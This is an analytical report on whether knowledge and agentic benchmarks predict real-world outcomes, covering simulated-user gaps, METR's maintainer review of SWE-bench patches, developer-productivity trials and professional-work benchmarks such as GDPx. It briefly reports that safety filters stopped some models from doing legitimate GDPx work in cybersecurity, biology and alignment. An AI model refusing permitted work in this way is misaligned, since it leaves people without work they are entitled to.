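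Merali's grades are strong evidence for this point because they rose with compute while the professionals' grades did not, even though both came from the same tasks. Those tasks resembled the real work much more closely than most agentic benchmarks do. A long agentic test might show whether a model can find a missing fact in a database, but it would not show whether a worried patient mentions the symptom that matters, or whether a consultant leaves a good paragraph unchanged.

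Tests such as τ-bench partly imitate real interaction by having a second model play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 165 of its tasks with 451 real people as customers and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative, behaved more alike, and tended to give all their details at once. When the agent made a mistake, they adjusted without complaint, while real people objected. The agent succeeded more often with simulated users than with real people, and whether it passed a task had little relation to how people rated the service.

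Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a more complicated pattern in the retail tasks. They chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, defined by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. With real American users, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs. Chance probably explains some of this, because GPT-4o could fail five times in a row on a task it can sometimes complete.

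The overall success rates were closer. The tasks were chosen so that the agent would average 50 per cent success with simulated users, and it succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time with American participants. Its success rate was 50.6 per cent with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulated users matched the first group well but overstated results for the second by more than 10 points. Across the full retail set, GPT-4o's score ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent depending only on which model played the customer.

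Better simulators may narrow these gaps. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users on how faithfully they follow their briefs, but warns that a high score does not make them realistic and calls for a blinded study with people. Even the people in the τ-bench studies were playing customers from written instructions, so real customers might behave differently from both them and the simulated users.

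Both τ-bench studies also held the agent fixed, which was sensible for testing simulators. They therefore provide considerable evidence about whether the benchmark accurately estimates an agent's success rate, but none about whether it ranks agents correctly.

All of this applies to assistance and conversation. If a company wants a model to process invoices overnight with nobody involved, no user is there to get confused, and an agentic test without a human user may be a good match.

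### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison needs a knowledge score, an agentic score and the same measure of user success for every model. For medical advice, researchers could randomly assign people to different models and record how often they chose the right course of action. They would also score each model on medical questions and on an agentic task that requires it to question a simulated patient, then check which score better predicted users' results. None of the studies described here did this.

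Comparing models of similar age removes the shared trend, but the study then needs many users per model, because people's results may differ little between such models. Suppose the true success rates of different models' users average 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 100 users per model, chance alone moves each measured rate by about 4.9 points, so the measured rates have a reliability of only 0.51. A benchmark with a true correlation of 0.8 with user success would then show a correlation of about 0.57, even if its own scores had no noise. With 400 users per model, it would show about 0.72.

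Eight models are also far too few to show which of two reasonable tests is the better predictor, because an observed correlation of 0.72 would have a 95 per cent interval from about 0.03 to 0.94. Merali's 13 models are an improvement, and adding benchmark scores for them would be cheap. But the analysis of compute and working time used 316 pieces of work, about 24 per model, so the main expense would be recruiting many more people.

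## Agentic coding scores and software that gets used

Software provides the best data for comparing agentic scores with outcomes, because programmers keep records of which changes they accept. On GitHub, someone who wants to change a project submits a pull request, a proposed patch with a description. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then merges the patch into the main version of the code or asks for changes.

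A SWE-bench score counts patches that pass the tests, but people often read it as the share of real faults an agent can fix. For example, *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites SWE-bench Verified scores above 70 per cent as part of its case for replacing human reviewers with agents.

### Asking the maintainers

Whitfill, Wu and colleagues (2026) of METR tested that reading in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. They recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three of the benchmark's 12 projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and agents passed the tests about as often on these tasks as on the full set.

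The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the published counts, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers used the other 31 to help check whether the tests reject good work, and found that this happened on only one of 27 issues. They therefore treated every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject.

Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood before the fault was fixed. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, although they could sometimes have guessed. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, but they knew that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which a real contributor would often have to supply.

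Maintainers do not always agree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches. The projects had already merged every one of them, yet the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent. METR used this figure as the baseline for a good patch:

adjusted acceptance = raw acceptance / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34 per cent of tasks, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50 per cent. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

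Acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards (standard error 2.7). These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 per cent of tasks and had its patch accepted on about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after the adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that reviewers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. If the maintainers recognised some of the human patches, the baseline is too high and the agents look worse than they should. The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, and METR's standard error doesn't include the uncertainty from that small sample. Sampling error alone means the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55 to 81 per cent, which would make the gap about 16 to 30 points, large even at the low end.

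### What the tests missed

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not properly fix the fault, some broke other code, and others worked but were poorly written, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the fault. Claude Opus 4 then passed the tests on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but acceptance barely rose because reviewers rejected many of the new passes for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, and its test score rose less, as it passed only three more tasks than Opus 4.

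METR's *Research Update* had found a similar gap in a smaller comparison in August 2025, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the human developers' tests 38 per cent of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge.

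Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do the main job correctly. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four ready, about a third of the time the original work took. A patch that fails review can therefore still save time, and counting merges does not measure that saving.

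The result of none in 15 is compatible with the later study's higher acceptance rates, because the earlier comparison applied a stricter standard to harder work. Its reviewers counted missing tests as a failure, while the maintainers in 2026 ignored missing tests. Its human patches averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later sample. The earlier reviewers were also not maintainers, and their time estimates were rough.

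Both comparisons used mature projects with strict rules. METR points out that much software has looser standards for documentation and formatting, so the gap between tests and acceptance could be smaller in a start-up's new code.

### Level, rank and gain

The SWE-bench score clearly failed as a measure of the absolute level of performance. The gap appeared in all three projects, though its size varied, and it remained when METR counted a patch as successful if a maintainer judged it at least 80 per cent of the way to being ready.

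The results for rank are less clear. METR converted both sets of results into 50 per cent time horizons, using the benchmark's estimates of how long each task takes a person.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
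| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The same models rank best and worst whether tests or maintainers judge the work, but GPT-5 drops from second place by tests to a tie for last by maintainers. The rank correlation between the two columns of horizons is about 0.46, which could easily arise by chance with only five models. The horizons are also imprecise, because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length and METR had to extrapolate.

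GPT-5's fall is less surprising given how close the test results were. Opus 4, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 tasks, respectively. The maintainers found clearer differences, mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. The benchmark would have been little help to someone choosing among the three.

The evidence on gain is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Test scores rose about 28 points a year, according to a rough calculation from the published counts and the models' release dates. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly (standard error 5.5), or about two-thirds as fast. The difference depends heavily on which models and projects the calculation includes. In the table, standard errors are in brackets, and a negative number in the last column means that acceptance rose faster than the test score.

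| Patches included | Test score minus acceptance (points) | Difference in yearly gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | -12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The second row includes only models that led the benchmark when they were released, which excludes GPT-5. Its standard error of 12.1 is so large that acceptance could be rising much more slowly than the test score or considerably faster, so Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence for slower gains weak.

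The study's most important stated limitation is that the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The study therefore shows that a test score is a poor estimate of how many patches are ready to merge as submitted, but it does not set an upper limit on what the models could do with feedback.

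It also used a single scaffold and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends replacing the benchmark because of growing contamination.

METR also did not compare the maintainers' decisions with a knowledge benchmark. Someone could look up GPQA scores for the same five models, but five models are too few to show which benchmark better tracks the maintainers' decisions.

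### Maintainers' standards as a benchmark

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blinded review with models released in 2026. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

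Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches earn points for qualities such as readability. Tests check whether the code works, while a language model grades style. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there do not detect the fault.

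In one task, the agent must write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same for now, so the patch would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The patch failed because the maintainer had made correct use of the function a requirement.

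In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50. By October, according to LLM Reference, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 per cent on the hardest 100 in version 1.1. The two scores on the hardest 100 differ in both the model and the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet.

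These results suggest that recent models still often fail to meet maintainers' standards on hard tasks. They don't show what share of ordinary patches a maintainer would accept, because Cognition chose hard tasks. Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the criteria, and they report fewer grading errors than on an older benchmark. Their announcement does not describe a blinded review, like METR's, of the passing patches. Such a review would be the most direct check on a company's claims about its own test.

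### From patches to working time

Even a patch that a maintainer would accept may not save anyone much time. METR measured the time tasks took in a randomised trial with AI tools from the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI (95 per cent interval, 2 to 39 per cent), although the developers had expected it to make them faster.

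At the time, leading models could complete 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR (2025) acknowledged that the slowdown was partly in tension with its own measurements of the length of tasks agents can complete. Whitfill and colleagues think the slowdown is slightly less surprising given that maintainers would not merge some patches that pass the tests. A developer who receives such a patch still has to read it, find what is wrong and correct it.

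The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. AI cut working time by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones, but both intervals include no effect. They range from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

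METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, largely because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people further.

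Other problems arose during the work. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

The missing tasks and developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks the true time saving is larger than its estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, makes deliberately generous assumptions about these tasks and developers and estimates a speed-up of about 20 per cent. That figure is better read as a rough scenario than a measurement.

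The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up is in the direction expected from rising benchmark scores. But two trials with such uncertain results aren't enough to compare the size of the improvement with the size of the rise in scores. METR plans to try shorter, more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each person either always or never uses AI. The last design would prevent developers from holding back individual tasks, but more people might refuse to join.

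### A company that doubled its pull requests

Studies that use company records don't have to persuade people to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software firm whose technical head announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

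The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of that increase came from AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues in the same months. They estimate that using AI multiplied output by 1.46 in their main analysis. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

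People do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, though a public target encourages it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the numbers of new features and bug fixes both rose faster than the total. He et al. could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

The share of pull requests merged fell gradually from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. These figures do not show that the code met the same standard as before, because the review process had changed. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

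Three important models came out during the study: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A jump in output when developers moved to each one would have been good evidence that higher scores lead to more work getting done. He and colleagues could not separate such jumps from the general increase in AI use. When they repeated the analysis with a made-up release in August 2025, a month with no real one, the apparent effect was as large as for the real models.

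Adopting AI was also associated with 44 per cent more pull requests in projects created since 2022, but only 12 per cent more in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. SWE-bench and METR's first trial both used old projects, so the same agent may help much more in a new one. However, the newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

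### More code, few more releases

A pull request has to pass through further stages before it becomes software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through several of those stages. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, so that few in the comparison group would be using the same tools.

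They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task. Commits, the small recorded changes that make up a project, rose by 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent when agents working alongside the developer were added, and 180 per cent with all three. The table shows how the combined effect shrank at later stages.

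| What the researchers counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a packaged version that users can install. Programmers may put more changes into each release, so a count of releases could miss some of the additional work. To look for effects on users, Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. Overall, the number of new apps rose, but their total use in their first three months did not. A growing share of the new apps did not attract even a modest audience.

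The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which AI's output and human effort are hard to substitute for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. As a simplified example, give the two equal weight, let *A* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort available to review and release it, and set both to 1 at the start:

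output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(-1/3)

If *A* rises to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. Beyond a certain point, a better coding agent adds almost nothing to output unless people can also review and release more code, or AI takes over those stages too.

A similar contrast appeared at an earlier stage of adoption. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

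### Misjudged patches or a queue for review

The gap between coding scores and finished software could arise because the tests pass inadequate patches, and also because good patches wait for people to review them, release them or find a use for them. A stricter grader would reject the inadequate patches, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for good ones.

The 24-point gap in METR's maintainer study reflects misjudgement rather than a shortage of reviewers, because the maintainers were paid to review each patch and decided on its merits. The company study is better evidence of a queue, since the number of pull requests there grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge, but they needed no more rounds of revision and were just as likely to be merged.

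The fall from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases is harder to explain by misjudgement alone. If maintainers always accepted 58 per cent of the patches that pass the tests, doubling the passing patches would also double the acceptable ones. Misjudgement would therefore account for the fall only if the additional commits were worth much less than the earlier ones. The unused apps make that possible, but Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether those apps were poor or simply hard to discover.

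Maintainers can also merge agents' mistakes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to speed up slow software. Maintainers merged 41 per cent of the agents' fixes, compared with 80 per cent of human ones. When the researchers measured 30 of the agents' merged fixes, 18 delivered the promised improvement and nine gave no significant gain or made things worse. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later repair were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. The agent that wrote the original code made about 70 per cent of the repairs.

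Merge rates could also rise without any improvement in the patches if reviewers look less closely each year. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI developers' public projects and found that people reviewed pull requests with traceable AI involvement less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who submits the work more than how reviewers treat AI. But human comments per line of code also declined.

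## Agentic scores and paid work outside software

Programming has far more agentic benchmarks than other professions, so an agent's published scores may be a poor guide to how well it would draft a contract or design a building. How well those scores predict performance in the wider economy depends first on which jobs the benchmarks cover.

### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

Wang and colleagues compared the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with the work Americans do. They built two catalogues of work from O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks and activities. One sorts work by field, from 23 job families down to single tasks such as preparing journal entries. The other sorts it into 41 activities that many jobs share, such as getting information.

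The researchers used GPT-5 to list every field and activity involved in each benchmark task. A request to summarise a quarter's sales for a manager, for example, might involve several. The 43 benchmarks hold 72,342 tasks, many of them nearly alike, so the researchers sampled from the larger benchmarks until further tasks added almost no new kinds of work, which left 10,288 tasks. Two people checked 90 of the results, and their agreement with the model was about 90 per cent.

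The tasks in the 43 benchmarks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6 per cent of American workers, and mainly involved programming. Management made up only 1.4 per cent of the examples, law 0.3 per cent, and architecture and engineering 0.7 per cent, although the researchers estimate that 88, 70 and 71 per cent of the work in those fields, respectively, is digital. Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families (56.5 per cent), while SWE-bench alone covered three.

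The 7.6 per cent figure overstates the imbalance, because total employment includes cooks and cleaners, whose work a computer agent mostly cannot attempt. The comparison with management and law is fairer. The method also counts tasks without considering how much attention they get, so 300 online shopping errands count for more than the 220 public tasks of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Coding ability may also carry over to other fields, since an agent that can write programs can use one to reconcile accounts. Wang and colleagues accept this last point but argue that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to other kinds of work.

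The benchmarks cover work activities as unevenly as they cover fields. Their tasks mostly involve getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1 and 2.4 per cent of employment by the researchers' weighting. Very few involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

Wang and colleagues also studied records of agents at work. They divided each run into purposeful steps, such as adjusting the fonts on a slide, and measured a task's complexity by the number of its smallest steps. Even in software engineering, where agents do comparatively well, success fell sharply as complexity rose. In most fields outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had more than six steps, so the benchmarks can't show how agents would handle longer tasks there. The measure is imperfect because it counts the steps agents took, and a roundabout route may make a task look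 more complex. But the fall in success is consistent with METR's finding that agents fail more often on longer tasks.

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps when they divided digital work into 55 subfields. Together, 16 major benchmarks left 13 of those subfields untouched. Wang and colleagues blame benchmark makers' preference for tasks that are easy to state and check. The gaps matter because a test's relevance to the job may count for more than its format.

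### Benchmarks made from professional work

Several newer benchmarks take their tasks from professionals in fields outside software. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025. A month later, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a test built from freelance projects. Sun and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam from work that experts had already completed. AA-Briefcase (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing AA-Briefcase*, 2026) simulates long projects inside companies. The newest is GDPx, which SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, published on 2 November 2026.

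| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | How graders judge the work | Best overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks by professionals in 44 occupations | Experts compare it blindly with a professional's work | As good or better on about half of the public tasks (September 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects, mostly from freelance platforms | Trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% of projects (October 2025) |
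| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 tasks based on experts' projects | Programs check it against a reference or rubric | About 1 task in 4 (July 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks in four simulated company projects | Pass-or-fail checks, plus comparisons with other models' work | Every check passed on 3% of tasks (June 2026) |
| GDPx | Tasks in 11 fields from 14 specialist suppliers | Pass or fail in some fields, partial credit in others | 12% (November 2026) |

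The July figure for Agents' Last Exam comes from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, and the GDPx figure comes from Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. The results for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are more than a year old and cover models that developers have since replaced several times. Artificial Analysis now runs GDPval's tasks on newer models, but it rates the models against one another, so a high rating doesn't show that a model outperforms the professionals.

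The same agents can look far more capable on standard agentic tests. Sun and colleagues report that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 82 per cent on Terminal-Bench when it ran on GPT-5.5, but below 50 per cent on the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam and under 10 per cent on the hardest. It was still the strongest agent they tried, so its Terminal-Bench score was not misleading about which agent would come first, but it greatly overstated the share of professional tasks Codex could finish.

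### From one half to 2.5 per cent in a month

The results for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index look hard to reconcile. The two benchmarks appeared within weeks of each other, tested models of about the same generation, and set almost the same standard, that the model's work should be at least as good as a professional's. Yet the best models met that standard about half the time on GDPval and 2.5 per cent of the time on the Remote Labor Index.

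Missing information is not a likely explanation. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that GDPval's prompts include everything the model needs. The freelance projects do too, because Mazeika and colleagues obtained each brief and its files from the person who had done the job.

The kind of work probably explains more of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval tests activities that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. They think success on it shows that AI could help people with their work, not that it could take over whole projects. Their own set has a much larger share of design, architecture, animation, and audio and video production. Its projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, more than twice as long as the tasks in earlier comparable benchmarks. It is hard to tell how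 much of the difference is due to length alone, because 3D animation projects, for example, are both long and highly visual.

Experts' judgements on GDPval may also have favoured the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 did well against the human experts on 48 per cent of PowerPoint presentations and 46 per cent of PDFs, but only 14 per cent of plain text files. GPT-5 also did worst on plain text, at 22 per cent. The Decoder suspects that neat layout impressed the graders even when the content was no better. If so, the overall figure of about half partly measures presentation, though the tasks that call for plain text may instead be harder for models.

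Grader agreement is a weakness in both tests. GDPval's human experts agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time on the public tasks, according to SemiAnalysis, as cited in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Mazeika and colleagues report agreement above 94 per cent, but two evaluators who each rejected 97.5 per cent of the work at random would agree 95 per cent of the time. When nearly everything fails, a high agreement rate is little evidence that evaluators would pick out the same successes.

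The share of projects completed on the Remote Labor Index is also a poor measure of progress, because scores are so low. A result of 2.5 per cent amounts to about six projects, and an agent could improve a great deal without completing a seventh. Mazeika and colleagues therefore had evaluators compare pairs of AI submissions and say which came closer to completing the project. On that measure, newer models were steadily improving. GDPval, a work-like test, could register improvement at a time when MMLU, the best-known knowledge test, could not. Transformer reports that the win rate of OpenAI's models on GDPval rose from roughly 10 to 35 per cent in a year, while the best models already had near-perfect scores on MMLU. These figures don't show whether the models' usefulness to employers rose by as much.

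### When the agent has to find the facts

SemiAnalysis argues that GDPval is out of date because its prompts supply all the context, whereas gathering context is a large part of most jobs. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), expert graders rated 89 per cent of GDPval's public tasks as well specified. Managers' emails rarely specify tasks that clearly.

In one GDPx finance task, a fund is buying about 62 per cent of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files. Agents get up to eight hours per task. Every model scored zero in law, and in finance only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero.

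AA-Briefcase can be used to estimate how much having to search for information lowers a model's score. Its projects contain nearly 2,000 files, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict one another. For each check, Artificial Analysis worked out how many of these files a model had to read to pass. The stronger models passed about 55 per cent of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40 per cent of those that needed five or more files, while weaker models had a larger drop.

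A drop of 15 points is substantial, but it can't by itself explain why the best model passed every check on only 3 per cent of tasks. The stronger models failed nearly half the checks even when they had nothing to search for. Checks that draw on many files may also be harder in other ways, so searching may account for less than 15 points.

The reasons for failure also changed as models improved. Weak models most often missed relevant files, or submitted unusable work or nothing. Strong models more often completed the job but overlooked some of its requirements, including ones that appeared only in the files. A benchmark that spells out every requirement would miss much of what still goes wrong with the best models.

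### One missed requirement

Strict marking is the main reason for the 3 per cent result. Surge AI's test GDP.pdf shows the effect of strict marking because the company published two scores for the same answers. The test has 100 requests based on professional documents, such as reconciling revenue figures across several reports, and each answer has to meet a list of criteria. Surge AI found that GPT-5.5 met 76.76 per cent of the criteria on average, but met all of them on only 25 per cent of tasks.

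The two figures diverge because small chances of failure compound across criteria, as they do across the steps of a long job. If a task had five independent criteria and a model had a 77 per cent chance of meeting each, it would meet all five 27 per cent of the time. Real criteria are not independent, but strict scores still tend to stay very low for a long time and then rise quickly, while scores with partial credit rise more evenly.

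Whether all-or-nothing grading or partial credit is closer to real work depends on the job. A lawyer can't send a contract with one wrong clause, but a client may accept a presentation with an inconsistent font. Treating every criterion as essential will therefore underestimate how much work clients would accept. Partial credit will overestimate it, because clients don't pay for a reconciliation that is only 77 per cent complete. FrontierCode, the coding test based on maintainers' standards, separates faults that would stop a merge from those that would not, and professional benchmarks could do the same.

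Later models have done better on GDP.pdf, where Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* lists a best strict score of 33.4 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. This score is not directly comparable with the best score of 12 per cent on GDPx, because the two numbers measure different things. menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that GDPx uses pass-or-fail marking in some fields and partial credit in others, then averages three attempts at each task and gives all 11 fields equal weight. The 12 per cent is therefore an average mark and not quite the share of jobs completed, although some press reports treat it as that share.

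The average also covers very uneven results. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in law and finance, so it must have averaged about 15 per cent in the other nine fields. It lost some marks because safety filters stopped it from doing some of the work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The filters also stopped GPT-6 Astra from doing some of this work, and Tamindir reports that GPT-6 Astra would rank first without those three fields.

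### Whether the new benchmarks agree with one another

If these benchmarks measure a general ability to do professional work, they should rank models in a similar order. Six models have both GDPx results and ratings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* from early November 2026. The ratings combine the share of checks passed with comparisons of analysis and presentation. The table uses the best entry for each model.

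| Model | GDPx score (%) | AA-Briefcase rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0 | 1800 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9 | Not in the top 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6 | Not in the top 15 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 9.0 | 1729 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.5 | 1669 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.9 | 1637 |

The four models with scores on both tests rank in the same order on each, so their rank correlation is 1. Four unrelated pairs of scores would match this way about once in 24 times. The fifteenth AA-Briefcase entry has a rating of 1629, so if Artificial Analysis also tested the other two models, both ranked below Grok 4.7. The rank correlation for all six models would then be only 0.09 or 0.14, depending on which of the two ranked last.

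This is a rough calculation on a tiny sample, and the difference between 1 and 0.1 mostly shows how much two models can affect the result. It should still make buyers cautious, because GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon rank near the top of one test of professional work and may rank much lower on another. Different scaffolds may explain part of the gap. On GDPx, models used their own developers' agents where possible, while Artificial Analysis ran all its models on one scaffold of its own. The tests also cover different fields. GDPx includes chip design and biology, while AA-Briefcase concentrates on data science, product management and corporate strategy.

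Small gaps in the ratings mean little. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase with 1813 to Opus 5.5's 1800, but each rating has a margin of error of about 12 points. On Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5 scored 1741, 1733 and 1730 at the settings listed, with margins of error of about 20 points.

These results can't show whether knowledge or agentic benchmarks better predict professional work. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra on both the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond and GDPx, but a random guess would pick the winner of a single pair half the time. Artificial Analysis plots AA-Briefcase ratings against its Intelligence Index. At launch, models with a higher index generally did better, although Google's models did worse than expected from their index and GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 did better. The index mixes knowledge and agentic tests, so this relationship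 can't show which kind better predicts the ratings.

### Finished projects without a client

Even the most realistic of these benchmarks does not record whether anyone paid for the work. The Remote Labor Index reports "dollars earned", but this is the total cost of the human professionals' versions of the projects an agent completed. No client bought the agent's work. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would have accepted it. This is a sensible substitute, but a real client might ask for changes, settle for something worse at a tenth of the price, or refuse AI work altogether.

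The need to grade the work also affects which jobs the benchmarks include. Mazeika and colleagues began with 64 categories of freelance work and ruled out 21, including those that require physical labour and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped projects that required dealing with people. The final set covers 23 categories. Sun and colleagues tell contributors that "Design an RPG game with monsters" is not acceptable because there is no way to check whether the result is right. They suggest asking the agent to reproduce an existing game, which a program can compare with the original, although clients who hire game designers usually want a new game.

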